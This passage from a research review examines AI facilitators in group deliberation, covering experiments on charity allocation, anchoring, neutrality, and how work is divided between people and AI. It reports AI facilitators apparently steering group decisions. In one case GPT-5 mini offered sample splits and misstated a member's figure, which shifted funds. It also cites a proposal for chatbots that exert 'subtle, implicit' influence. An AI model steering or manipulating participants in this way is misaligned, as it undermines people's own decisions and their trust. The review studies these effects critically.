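Parisi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. They divided the typical squared difference between members' figures for the same charity by the typical squared difference between any two figures in the group, then subtracted the result from 1. Alpha is 1 when members' splits are identical and about 0 when they are no more alike than shuffled figures. They then rescaled alpha so that 1 became 100 and 0 became 25.

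This measure gives low scores to groups that favor nearly equal shares, even when their members almost agree. If one member chooses 34/33/33 and the other two choose 33/34/33, they differ by at most one point on any share, but the group scores only 33 because all its figures are close together. A group whose members choose 70/20/10, 60/20/20 and 60/30/10 differs by up to ten points on each share, yet scores about 95.

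The table shows the main results of the larger experiment.

| Measure | No facilitator | Summarizing | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus score before discussion | 88.7 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Consensus score after discussion | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| Share for the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Participants' messages per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
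| Participants' words per discussion | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Facilitator's words per discussion | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality in number of messages | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Felt heard (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfied with the outcome (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Consensus rose by 8.5 points with the summarizing facilitator and by 7.1 points in both other conditions. The differences were not significant. The paper calls the effects of facilitation consistently positive, but its averages show no gain from the principles-based facilitator.

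A larger effect would have been hard to achieve because at least half of the groups without a facilitator ended in perfect agreement, and the average for all such groups was only 4.1 points below the maximum. All the members had the same information about the charities, and the rules rewarded them for agreeing. A facilitator might do more for a group with a real conflict to resolve.

### Less money for one charity

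The share going to the Global Fund for Women, which supports organizations led by women, fell by 5.5 percentage points with the principles-based facilitator and 3.8 with the summarizing one (p < 0.001). An equal share in a round with three charities is 33.3%, so the larger drop is about a sixth of that.

The sums in this experiment were small. A rough calculation, which ignores the extra weight for groups that agreed, suggests that the two facilitators together cost the fund about $65 of the $6,281 that the larger experiment gave away. The same 5.5-point shift in a $10 million budget would move $550,000.

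The analysis was exploratory, because Parisi and colleagues had not listed steering among their research questions in advance or chosen their sample size to detect it. With nine charities and two facilitators, they had 18 chances to find a difference. A p-value below 0.001 would survive a standard correction for that many comparisons, which lowers the usual limit of 0.05 to about 0.003. But only about 75 groups in each condition considered the fund, each of them once. If the test counted the members of a group separately, it overstated the evidence, because people who have just agreed on a split give nearly the same figures.

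The smaller experiment offers weaker support. Its groups with Gemini gave more to the International Fund for Animal Welfare than groups without a facilitator. But every group in the smaller experiment had a facilitator, so the groups without one came from the larger experiment, which had different participants. A new experiment would be a much better test if researchers named the charities and the direction of the shift beforehand.

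### How a repeated number becomes an anchor

In the transcripts, facilitators often repeated the splits that members had proposed, including unusual ones, and this repetition might steer the group. People tend to adjust their own figures toward a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. A split that one person mentioned in passing can also look like an official proposal once the facilitator restates it. The shifts tended to be larger for charities to which people gave very different amounts, which fits this explanation because unusual proposals are more common there.

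In one group facilitated by Gemini, a member under the pseudonym Bear began by giving 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to an orphans' charity. Another member, Alligator, had given the animal charities 50% each but offered to change. The facilitator restated both splits and noted that Alligator's could leave the orphans with nothing. Nine seconds later, Bear offered to switch to 50% each as well. The facilitator then proposed 50/50/0, asked three times whether people were comfortable with it, and announced a unanimous decision.

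The facilitator did ask whether anyone wanted to argue for a "smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans, but that wording did little to encourage anyone to do so. All three members preferred animals, so they might have reached the same decision anyway.

GPT-5 mini went further in another group and offered three sample splits before anyone had stated a preference. One member replied "option b". The model later averaged the members' figures several times. In its last calculation, it used 40% as one member's figure for the rainforest charity, although that person had just written "20 for rainforest". The error moved about seven percentage points from aid for Sudan to the rainforest. Time ran out four seconds later, before anyone could object.

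GUIDE learned a rule against sample numbers that would have excluded the three options, but a facilitator can follow that rule and still repeat members' own figures.

Anchoring doesn't fully explain these results. Parisi and colleagues link it mainly to summarizing, but the larger drop came with the principles-based facilitator. Repeating an unusual split could raise a charity's share as easily as lower it, so it's unclear why the women's fund lost money with both facilitators.

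The principles-based facilitator may have had its effect by asking for reasons. The problem it detected most often was agreement without justification. Asking people to justify a donation could put a charity at a disadvantage if its work is hard to describe, and in one group without a facilitator, a member found the women's fund "too vague". The experiment did not test this explanation.

### Whether people were more included

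Many participants who preferred a facilitator said it made the discussion inclusive. Parisi and colleagues counted 90 such comments about the summarizing facilitator and 106 about the principles-based one. They call this an "illusion of inclusion", because participation was no more equal with a facilitator than without one.

The measure of inequality was the variance in the number of messages each member wrote, which is 0 when everyone writes equally often. It averaged 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarizing facilitator and 2.14 with the principles-based one. The standard errors were about 0.2, so chance could easily account for these differences. The principles-based facilitator diagnosed uneven participation 277 times in about 225 discussions, although it did not post a message after every diagnosis.

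There was little inequality to correct, since a variance of 2.22 means that members typically wrote about 1.5 messages more or fewer than the average of five. Counting messages also misses part of what people may mean by inclusion. Someone may feel more included when the facilitator repeats their point to the others, even if they write no more than before.

But participants' ratings after each discussion don't show that they felt more included with a facilitator. The average rating for feeling heard was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind. The supposed illusion therefore appears only in the reasons people gave for their preferences. Even there, people mentioned the summaries (141 comments) and the probing questions (134) more often than inclusion as reasons for liking either facilitator. The paper also reports greater trust in the process, but its published questionnaire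 has no question about trust.

A feeling of inclusion can also be accurate. In the host city experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, GPT-4o got more facts from the least active members. An organizer therefore needs to check participation in each case rather than infer it from how people describe the discussion.

Participants may have liked to see the facilitator working. In the smaller experiment, Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote more than 500 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote about 100 to 116. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 226, and the people in its groups wrote slightly more. Participants felt a little more heard with Haiku (4.3, against 4.1 with each of the others), but they preferred the other two models. A company that chose a facilitator by popularity could end up with one that leaves participants less room to contribute.

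People who cared more about how the money was divided were somewhat less likely to prefer having no facilitator (a correlation of −0.32), even though they had the most reason to worry about a facilitator steering the decision.

### Summarizing a group or adding what it lacks

A summary that contains only what the group has said may strengthen an opinion that like-minded members already share. Such groups tend to become more extreme after a discussion, which psychologists call group polarization. Members hear mostly arguments for their own side, and they may also adjust their views to fit in.

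In *Consensus or Diversity?*, presented at AIDEM 2026, Xia, Wang and colleagues tested whether an AI could counter this by bringing in missing views. Sixteen master's students in four groups discussed two Dutch climate policies, one requiring homeowners to improve the energy performance of their buildings and the other expanding offshore wind power in the North Sea. Each group discussed one policy with a "supportive" AI and the other with a "deliberative" one. After every two and a half minutes of discussion, the chat froze for half a minute while the AI posted its message.

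The supportive AI summarized common ground and remaining disagreements, looked up evidence, and suggested compromises. The deliberative AI worked in several steps.

1. Before the experiment, the researchers sorted more than 12,000 responses to a national survey into clusters of similar people. An LLM turned each cluster into a persona, a fictional person with a background, opinions and typical arguments.
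2. During the discussion, the AI compared what the students had said with these personas and picked one whose view was missing.
3. It worked out what that person would object to and searched a collection of documents for evidence.
4. It showed the group a card describing the persona and then posted the counterarguments.

The AI kept a record of the personas and arguments it had used, so that it could bring in new ones in later rounds.

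With the supportive AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they had already leaned. This was clearest in a group where three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. With the deliberative AI, most groups became more moderate. Students also found the deliberative AI more helpful for understanding other opinions, and the supportive one better at finding common ground. The respect and empathy students felt for other views did not differ significantly between the two AIs.

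Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive rather than conclusive, and four groups are too few to support firm conclusions. No group discussed a policy without an AI, so the supportive AI may not have caused the polarization. Groups with extreme opinions also tend to give somewhat milder answers when asked again, even if nothing has influenced them. A more moderate opinion isn't necessarily a better one, since a group may have good reasons for a strong view.

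Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, had tried a similar idea with 19 students at a citizens' assembly on making their campus more sustainable. The students were volunteers who already cared about the subject. An LLM followed their discussions and invented people the decisions might affect, such as the owner of a small local business. Human facilitators introduced these personas, and each group chose one to explore. At least two groups then wrote questions for an expert panel about how the university's plans would affect small businesses. Students said the tool raised perspectives they had overlooked, although some of the questions it suggested were too general to be useful.

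### Whether a facilitator can add content and stay neutral

Phillips and Phillips wanted a facilitator to contribute to a discussion's process but not its content. By that standard, an AI that argues for an absent person isn't neutral, however useful its arguments are.

One reason to keep the strict standard is that someone has to decide which views are missing. Suppose a facilitator tells the Mill Street group that a disabled resident may need to drive home at weekends. This is a fair point that nobody has made, but the facilitator could equally have mentioned children who would like to play in the street, which would have helped the other side. A facilitator can never speak for everyone who is absent, so the choice of whom to mention can affect the decision.

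A facilitator's words may also influence a group more than a member's do. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, measured this with 107 students voting on their own course's requirements. Human moderators read three short scripted statements in each discussion. Some scripts were neutral. Others favored one option, and moderators with those scripts could also nod or shake their heads.

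The less popular writing requirement got 17% of students' votes under a neutral moderator and about 20 percentage points more under a moderator who supported it. A separate vote on exams shifted by about the same amount toward the less popular option. The moderators felt "paralyzed" by their scripts and thought they had little influence.

Invented speakers may also replace real ones. One student told Fulay and Roy that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". An organizer who can simulate a small business owner in seconds has less reason to invite one. LLMs also tend to predict the opinions of minority groups less accurately, so an invented member of such a group may be a caricature.

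A counterargument is that a facilitator that adds nothing isn't neutral either, because a discussion reflects who happened to attend and a faithful summary passes that bias on. Summaries can also add bias. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 LLMs on large collections of written opinions. Their summaries represented people who thought they held a minority view less well than they represented everyone else. On tariff policy, the gap was as large as 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most 0.002 between randomly chosen sets of opinions. The scores came from a model that agreed only moderately with human judges, but the gap went in the same direction for every summarizer.

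A rule about taking turns can also shift decisions, though few people would call it biased. Some groups in Spada and Vreeland's experiment had a rule that nobody could speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak. In the vote on writing requirements, this rule raised support for the less popular option by about 17 points, nearly as much as a moderator's open support did. It had no significant effect in the vote on exams.

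Even if every design has some influence, designers can at least make their choices explicit. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements meant to express a group's common ground. It drafts many statements, predicts how each participant would rank them, and picks a winner using ranked-choice voting rules.

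In tests of Tessler and colleagues' system, the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. After participants criticized a statement, the revised version gave minority opinions more than proportional weight. Either result could count as fair. Designers can change the rule for combining the rankings, for instance to give minorities more influence. Tessler and colleagues see this as an advantage because the choice is open to inspection.

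The Stanford video platform described earlier expresses no opinions, writes no summaries and doesn't correct false statements, according to Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*. But when it privately encourages a quiet person to speak, it can suggest an argument the group has barely discussed, taken from a balanced list that the organizers checked beforehand. The organizers still decide what goes on the list, but both sides can examine it before the discussion starts, which they can't do with a persona that an LLM invents halfway through.

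Much of the disagreement comes from using "neutral" to mean either that a facilitator favors no option or that it leaves the decision unchanged. No facilitator can promise the second if even a rule about taking turns can move votes. A facilitator that adds missing arguments can still be impartial if it follows a published rule that applies to every side and tells participants which points it added. But it should not claim that it only manages the process.

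A facilitator that only summarizes also needs checking. Both prompts in the larger charity experiment called for neutrality, and one charity still appears to have lost money. An organizer can test for this by running some groups without the facilitator and comparing their decisions with those of the facilitated groups.

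## Dividing the work between people and the AI

An organizer who suspects that an AI facilitator is steering a group can also give it a smaller role. An AI can run the discussion alone, advise a human facilitator, keep a shared record while the group runs its own discussion, or prepare each member privately beforehand.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitates alone | Chooses and sends every intervention | Designing the process and stepping in if something goes wrong |
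| Advises a human facilitator | Suggests messages | Deciding what to send, and everything the suggestions don't cover |
| Keeps a shared record | Writes down and arranges what people say | Deciding what to discuss, when to move on and whom to ask |
| Prepares members | Questions each person beforehand | The whole discussion |

### Running the whole discussion

Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, had LLMs run an entire class exercise. Their system adapts Judgment Call, a workshop game about the effects of new technology. Groups of three science and engineering students imagined designing a contact lens with a camera that stores memories. They listed the people it might affect, wrote product reviews as those people, picked out problems and proposed solutions. Three GPT-4o characters, each with a different approach to ethics, took part in each discussion, and another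 GPT-4o agent facilitated.

The facilitator opened each group discussion with 90 seconds of free brainstorming. It then gave everyone 15 seconds to press a button if they wanted to speak, and called on those who did in random order. After nine minutes it told the group to wrap up. It summarized the ideas at the end of each phase. In early tests the model had left out some ideas and invented others when it summarized everything at once, so the designers had it check contributions one at a time and add only those that weren't already on the list.

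Students said the facilitator kept the discussion on schedule and gave them confidence that it was getting somewhere. Some disliked waiting for a turn, and one said the format made it hard to explore any idea in depth. The designers had slowed the AI participants to 150 words a minute, but one student still said that "the AI spoke so quickly" that they couldn't take it all in. The student meant the AI agents in general, and found the facilitator's summaries useful for catching up.

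The 45 students rated their awareness of ethical issues and their reasoning about consequences much higher after the session. But the study had no comparison group, and an hour of talking about ethics without AI might have had a similar effect. The study is better evidence that an LLM can get a group through a class session on time than that it teaches ethics well.

The facilitator also decided which ideas the group would take forward, keeping at most ten affected groups of people, eight problems and eight solutions. That matters little in a class exercise, but in a public consultation, dropping the ninth problem would be a decision about content, and letting the participants vote on it would be safer.

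Even when an AI facilitates the discussion, people can still help. A trained human facilitator was available throughout every session that Seo and colleagues ran. On the Stanford video platform, supervisors can follow the discussions and send nudges themselves, and participants can contact a help desk without leaving the conversation.

The Stanford platform has the longest record of running discussions without a human moderator in the room. According to Gelauff and colleagues, more than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. They cite a randomized trial in Finland that compared discussions on the platform, without a human moderator, with human-moderated discussions in person and by ordinary video call. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three.

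This is good evidence that software can do the moderator's job in events like these. But the job is fairly narrow, because the platform was built for discussions in which people exchange views and don't have to agree. A group that has to agree on a budget needs more help than a speaking queue and a timed agenda.

### Suggesting messages to a human facilitator

A program that only advises can make mistakes without the group seeing them. *SolutionChat* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2020) tested this arrangement before LLMs were in common use. Its program gave the moderator of a text chat prewritten messages to send with one click. Under an opinion, it might offer "Can you provide some evidence?" Every three minutes, it suggested a reminder of the time left and a question to a named member. A panel beside the chat showed the stages of the discussion and a list of main opinions, to which anyone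 could add a message.

The researchers recruited 55 students in 12 groups and randomly picked a moderator from each group. Each group discussed three campus problems for 20 minutes each, one with a basic chat, one with the panel added, and one with both the panel and the suggestions.

| Average per discussion | Basic chat | Panel | Panel and suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator's messages about stages, time and voting | 7.00 | 7.50 | 13.17 |
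| Moderator's summaries | 3.37 | 1.42 | 1.67 |
| Moderator's requests for evidence, detail or a clearer scope | 3.42 | 3.33 | 4.50 |
| How well people could follow the main opinions (1 to 7) | 4.93 | 5.75 | 5.71 |

Moderators with suggestions sent significantly more messages about running the discussion than moderators with the basic chat. Participants also thought the moderators with suggestions introduced the stages and handled lulls better. With the panel, moderators summarized less, and everyone else followed the discussion more easily. But the increase in requests for evidence and detail was not significant, and participants saw no improvement in how well moderators guided them toward objective and balanced opinions.

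Lee and colleagues think people who could see the structure may have needed less such guidance. Another likely reason is that prewritten messages suit some tasks better than others. "Shall we proceed to the next stage?" works in almost any discussion, but a moderator who asks for evidence has to know which claim needs it.

Moderators sent 280 messages with the full system, of which 126 were suggestions and 154 were their own. They wrote almost the same number, 158, with the panel alone, so the suggestions mostly added messages instead of saving moderators from writing them. The researchers didn't measure whether the groups reached better conclusions.

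In the Mill Street discussion, the program could suggest asking C for evidence that the closure would stop deliveries. A moderator who lives nearby and knows that D runs the bakery could ignore the suggestion and ask D instead. This is the main advantage of leaving the choice to a person, but it depends on the person having something to add. Moghaddam and Alipour cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Those experiments weren't about facilitation, but they are a reason to test a human facilitator with an AI adviser against each alone.

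### Keeping the record while the group steers

Some groups have no facilitator for an AI to advise. *EchoMind* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that listens to a meeting and maps the discussion on a large screen. The map uses a simplified version of IBIS, the scheme behind D-Agree, with only issues and "positions" (ideas or possible answers). The group chooses one issue to focus on, and GPT-4o adds what people say about that issue beneath it. The program can also suggest new issues, but it can't delete anything, and it stops updating a position once someone has edited it.

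Four teams of four students each held two half-hour discussions about products for elderly people, one using EchoMind and the other using a program that added key points to an ordinary document. One member of each team acted as facilitator and operated both programs. Participants found the EchoMind discussions better organized and were more satisfied with them. The researchers also counted useful contributions, such as raising an issue or evaluating an earlier point, and found about 56 per discussion with EchoMind and 44 with the document. These results are only suggestive, because there were only four discussions with each program and two of the authors did the counting.

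In the study, EchoMind captured 49 of the 52 key points that the researchers had identified in a sample of excerpts. It was less helpful in deciding where the discussion should go next. The teams changed focus 24 times, 7 times to an issue EchoMind had suggested and 17 times to one that people had typed in themselves.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o could have changed the focus automatically. Given the conversation and the map at 150 moments, it predicted 50 changes. Only 14 matched what the team had done, a precision of 28%, and it missed 10 of the 24 real changes. The researchers think people often moved on because of an unspoken sense of what they still had to cover. A newer model might do better, but it would still have to guess what that was.

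The teams stayed active when they used the map. They discussed and confirmed 20 of the 24 changes of focus together, and the researchers counted slightly more acts of facilitation by members with EchoMind than with the document (10.25 against 8.75 per discussion). Inexperienced facilitators who followed the instructions, such as to announce each change of focus, got better reactions from their teams than experienced facilitators who didn't.

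A record can do little to get silent members to speak, however. In the Mill Street discussion, the map might show the weekend closure as a position and "How would the shops get their deliveries?" as an issue below it. D could see the question on the screen and answer it without being called on. But if D and E said nothing, the map would still look complete, and another member would have to notice that they were missing from it.

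### Preparing people before they meet

The AI can also finish its work before the discussion starts. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. The groups discussed ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), or police use of live facial recognition.

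Before the discussion, everyone read the same short introduction to the policy. Some participants then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that used Gemma 4, an open model from Google. It asked what they thought, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone on the other side might reason. Its instructions were to stay neutral and not to press anyone to change their mind. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and a third set watched an unrelated video. Everyone in a discussion group had the same preparation, and no AI took part in the discussion.

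The researchers scored the discussions with an adapted version of the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed to measure how well people justify their views, respect others and look for agreement. Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than those that had watched the video (Cohen's d = 0.31) and those that had written alone (d = 0.27). About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Writing alone had no detectable effect on the score.

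The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start, where d rose to 0.38 compared with the video. In the 88 groups without opposing views, all three kinds of preparation gave similar results. This limits how much preparation can help prevent early agreement, since the groups most likely to agree too soon are those whose members already think alike.

The scores also need some caution because the same LLM that had talked to the participants assigned them. A second model and a human check of 108 messages supported the scoring. Still, people who have just spent seven minutes putting their reasons into words may write fuller messages, and the index gives higher scores to fuller justifications. Better-argued messages improve a policy discussion, but they don't guarantee a better decision, and these questions had no correct answer to check decisions against.

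Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot reported slightly more empathy for the other side than those who had written alone (d = 0.15). Those who had written alone also ended up with slightly more extreme opinions than those who had watched the video. Having to answer the chatbot's questions may make it harder for people to simply rehearse their own case.

A chatbot that talks with people privately could also influence them without anyone else seeing it. Li and colleagues found little sign of this. About 30% of the chatbot's users changed their rating of the policy during the preparation, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. But by the end of the discussion, people's ratings in all three conditions had shifted by about the same amount and in the same directions, so the chatbot seems to have made some people reconsider earlier without changing their views more overall.

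A designer could also use the same arrangement to influence participants. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) proposes using chatbots that express opinions as "pre-discussion facilitators", and presents "subtle, implicit forms of influence" as part of their appeal. An organizer should at least tell participants whether the chatbot is designed to express opinions.

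On Mill Street, a neutral chatbot might ask C whether they know that the shops get deliveries at weekends or are assuming it. C could then ask a shopkeeper before the meeting. The same preparation might help D realize that the delivery days matter. But once the discussion began, nobody would be there to bring D into it or to stop B from mocking people.

### How a model's messages differ from a person's

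Knowing how a model and a person respond to the same moment in a discussion would help in deciding which work to hand over. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (Khan, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) compares the two at 199 points in recorded meetings. Teams of four play the staff of a company designing a remote control, and the project manager runs the meetings. At each point, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, the five turns before a remark by the manager and asked it for a facilitator's next message.

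The model averaged 38.5 words, compared with the managers' 23.5. The managers used more hedges (words that soften a statement), about 2.5 per 100 words compared with 1.2 for the model, calculated from the reported totals. The model used more words from the researchers' list of empathy terms, 30 against 3. It also used more of the vocabulary that the researchers associated with each phase of a design project, even when the prompt didn't name the phase.

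Whether the model stayed closer to the conversation depends on how one measures it. Khan and colleagues used three methods.

| Measure of distance from the preceding turns | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning, as a language model represents it | Managers further away (0.742 against 0.593) |
| Mix of topics, out of 15 that a program found in the texts | Model further away (0.744 against 0.540) |
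| Words in common, with rare words counting more | No difference |

These scores describe wording, and the researchers warn against using them to rank facilitators. A message can be far from what came before because it raises a useful question or because it is irrelevant. Counting empathy words doesn't show whether anyone felt understood. Nobody in a meeting received the model's messages, so the study can't show how a group would have reacted to them.

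Khan and colleagues also tried to score how directive each message was, which would have mattered most to an organizer, but their classifier agreed with human judgments no better than chance. The comparison therefore does not show whether the model gives people instructions more often than a manager does.

The human side of the comparison is also limited. The managers were playing a role and weren't professional facilitators, just as the human facilitators in the host city experiment were ordinary participants. A set of rules picked out the managers' turns, partly by looking for questions and phrases such as "what if", and nobody confirmed that the chosen turns were facilitation. The managers had been present for the whole meeting, while the model was given at most 180 words of it. Because the model had to write something every time, the study can't show when it would have stayed silent.

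### What professional facilitators would hand over

Professional facilitators have their own views on which tasks suit an AI. In early 2025, researchers at Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, interviewed 22 facilitators from six continents, including some who work on citizens' assemblies or in peacebuilding. Some of the facilitators then helped write the report, *Facilitation in the AI Era* (Beacock and Saltz, 2025).

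They said that most of the work happens before the discussion. A facilitator has to find out what a conversation is for, get participants and sponsors to agree on that purpose, and choose activities that suit it. A program that handles every message well can still run the wrong kind of meeting, and all four arrangements leave this preparation to people.

Most of the facilitators were more interested in AI that would let them do new things than in AI that would take over their existing work. They wanted help translating, recovering lost threads of a conversation and making technical material easier to learn from. The main exception was sorting large amounts of public input, where several thought LLMs could make an enormous difference. They also expected participants to accept AI more easily for this task, because it is obvious that a few people can't read thousands of submissions.

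They were skeptical about saving time during the discussion itself. Listening, changing one's mind and making compromises are slow, but people may support an agreement because they did that work together. A program that produces the same text in a minute could leave a group with a statement nobody feels bound by. Some facilitators deliberately hold a group back from deciding, whereas a program that moves everyone to the next stage on schedule does the opposite.

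The facilitators wanted a live summary of the discussion for themselves, but feared that showing it to participants could bias reactions, steer the outcome or worsen tensions. They also thought participants should be able to check and correct the AI's summaries. One way to address both concerns would be to show the summary to the facilitator throughout and to the group only at set points, when people have time to object.

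A program's perfect record of a discussion could also revive old disagreements. Facilitators often rely on people letting go of earlier complaints as the discussion progresses. EchoMind's users valued being able to return to earlier issues, but they were students designing a product. People on opposite sides of a long conflict may be better off without a map of everything they said on the first day.

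Twenty-two interviews are too few to show what facilitators in general believe, and professionals have a financial reason to prefer tools that assist them to tools that replace them. Their argument about slow work is still worth testing. Researchers could compare groups that wrote their own agreements with groups that accepted a draft from an AI, asking both a few months later whether they had kept to them.

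### Cost, reach and responsibility

The case for letting an AI work alone is strongest where the alternative is no facilitator. EchoMind's model cost about $1 per half-hour discussion, while the professional facilitators in a directory that Alsobay and colleagues consulted typically charged $1,500 to $3,000 a day. The two do different work, since EchoMind still needed a group member to run the discussion, but few school classes or residents' groups could afford a professional. If the 30,000 people on the Stanford platform had met in groups of ten, a single round of discussion would have needed moderators for 3,000 sessions.

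The moderator is only part of the expense. Moving a discussion online saves money on travel, rooms and catering, but Gelauff and colleagues note that organizers still have to recruit people and coordinate the event. Some participants lack a quiet room, a fast connection or experience with the software. Paying for internet access or childcare helps, but reduces the savings. Participants also miss the coffee breaks and shared meals that might have helped them understand one another better.

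Trust depends partly on who can catch the AI's mistakes. If an AI facilitates alone, nobody checks its summaries before the group sees them, and a participant has to be confident enough to correct the facilitator. If it makes suggestions to a human facilitator, that person can stop a bad one before it reaches the group, although a busy facilitator may approve it without reading it closely. If it keeps a shared record, every member can check the text on the screen. Mistakes are hardest to catch when the AI helps people prepare privately, because each person sees only their own conversation.

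These differences affect who should answer for a mistake. A facilitator who sends a suggested message has chosen to send it, and participants know whom to complain to. When a program sends messages on its own, the organizers need to name someone in advance who will handle complaints and who can stop the program and read its log. They also need to tell participants about this person, who otherwise can do little to help.

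When a decision has serious consequences, it therefore makes sense for the AI to keep the record or advise, and for people to choose the options and close the discussion. In a class exercise or an informal exchange of views, mistakes by an AI working alone do less harm, and the savings matter more.

### Losing the habit of self-organization

A group that always has a facilitator may stop facilitating its own discussions. One student in the ethics exercise liked not having to bring the others back to the subject, because the AI participants stayed on topic. Others felt less pressure to contribute, since the discussion could continue without them. Both effects are pleasant in a single class, but a team that meets every week also needs members who will point out that the discussion has wandered or that someone hasn't spoken when the program isn't available.

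There is little evidence on how serious this risk is. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, only 11 observed people and an AI together on more than one occasion. People lose skills over time, so researchers can't measure the loss in a single session. The reviewers also warn that repeated exposure to AI advice can reduce the distinct knowledge that made a person's contribution valuable. A group that has to pool what its members know would then have much less reason to meet.

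The effect may depend on which tasks the program takes over. EchoMind required members to choose each issue, and the members kept organizing the discussion. The Stanford designers left out any character who speaks as the moderator because they want the group to feel that it owns the conversation. The professionals in Jigsaw's study use small shared jobs, such as choosing which experts to hear or arranging the room, to get people used to working together. A program that takes over such jobs for efficiency would take away that practice in working together.

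Researchers could measure dependence by having some groups meet several times with an AI facilitator and then once without it, and comparing that last meeting with one held by groups that had met just as often on their own. The charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues allows a smaller test. Its groups had rounds with and without a facilitator in random order, so the existing data could show whether people shared the talking less evenly right after a facilitator was removed. But the rounds lasted only five minutes each, and ten minutes is unlikely to be long enough for people to lose a habit they formed over years of meetings.
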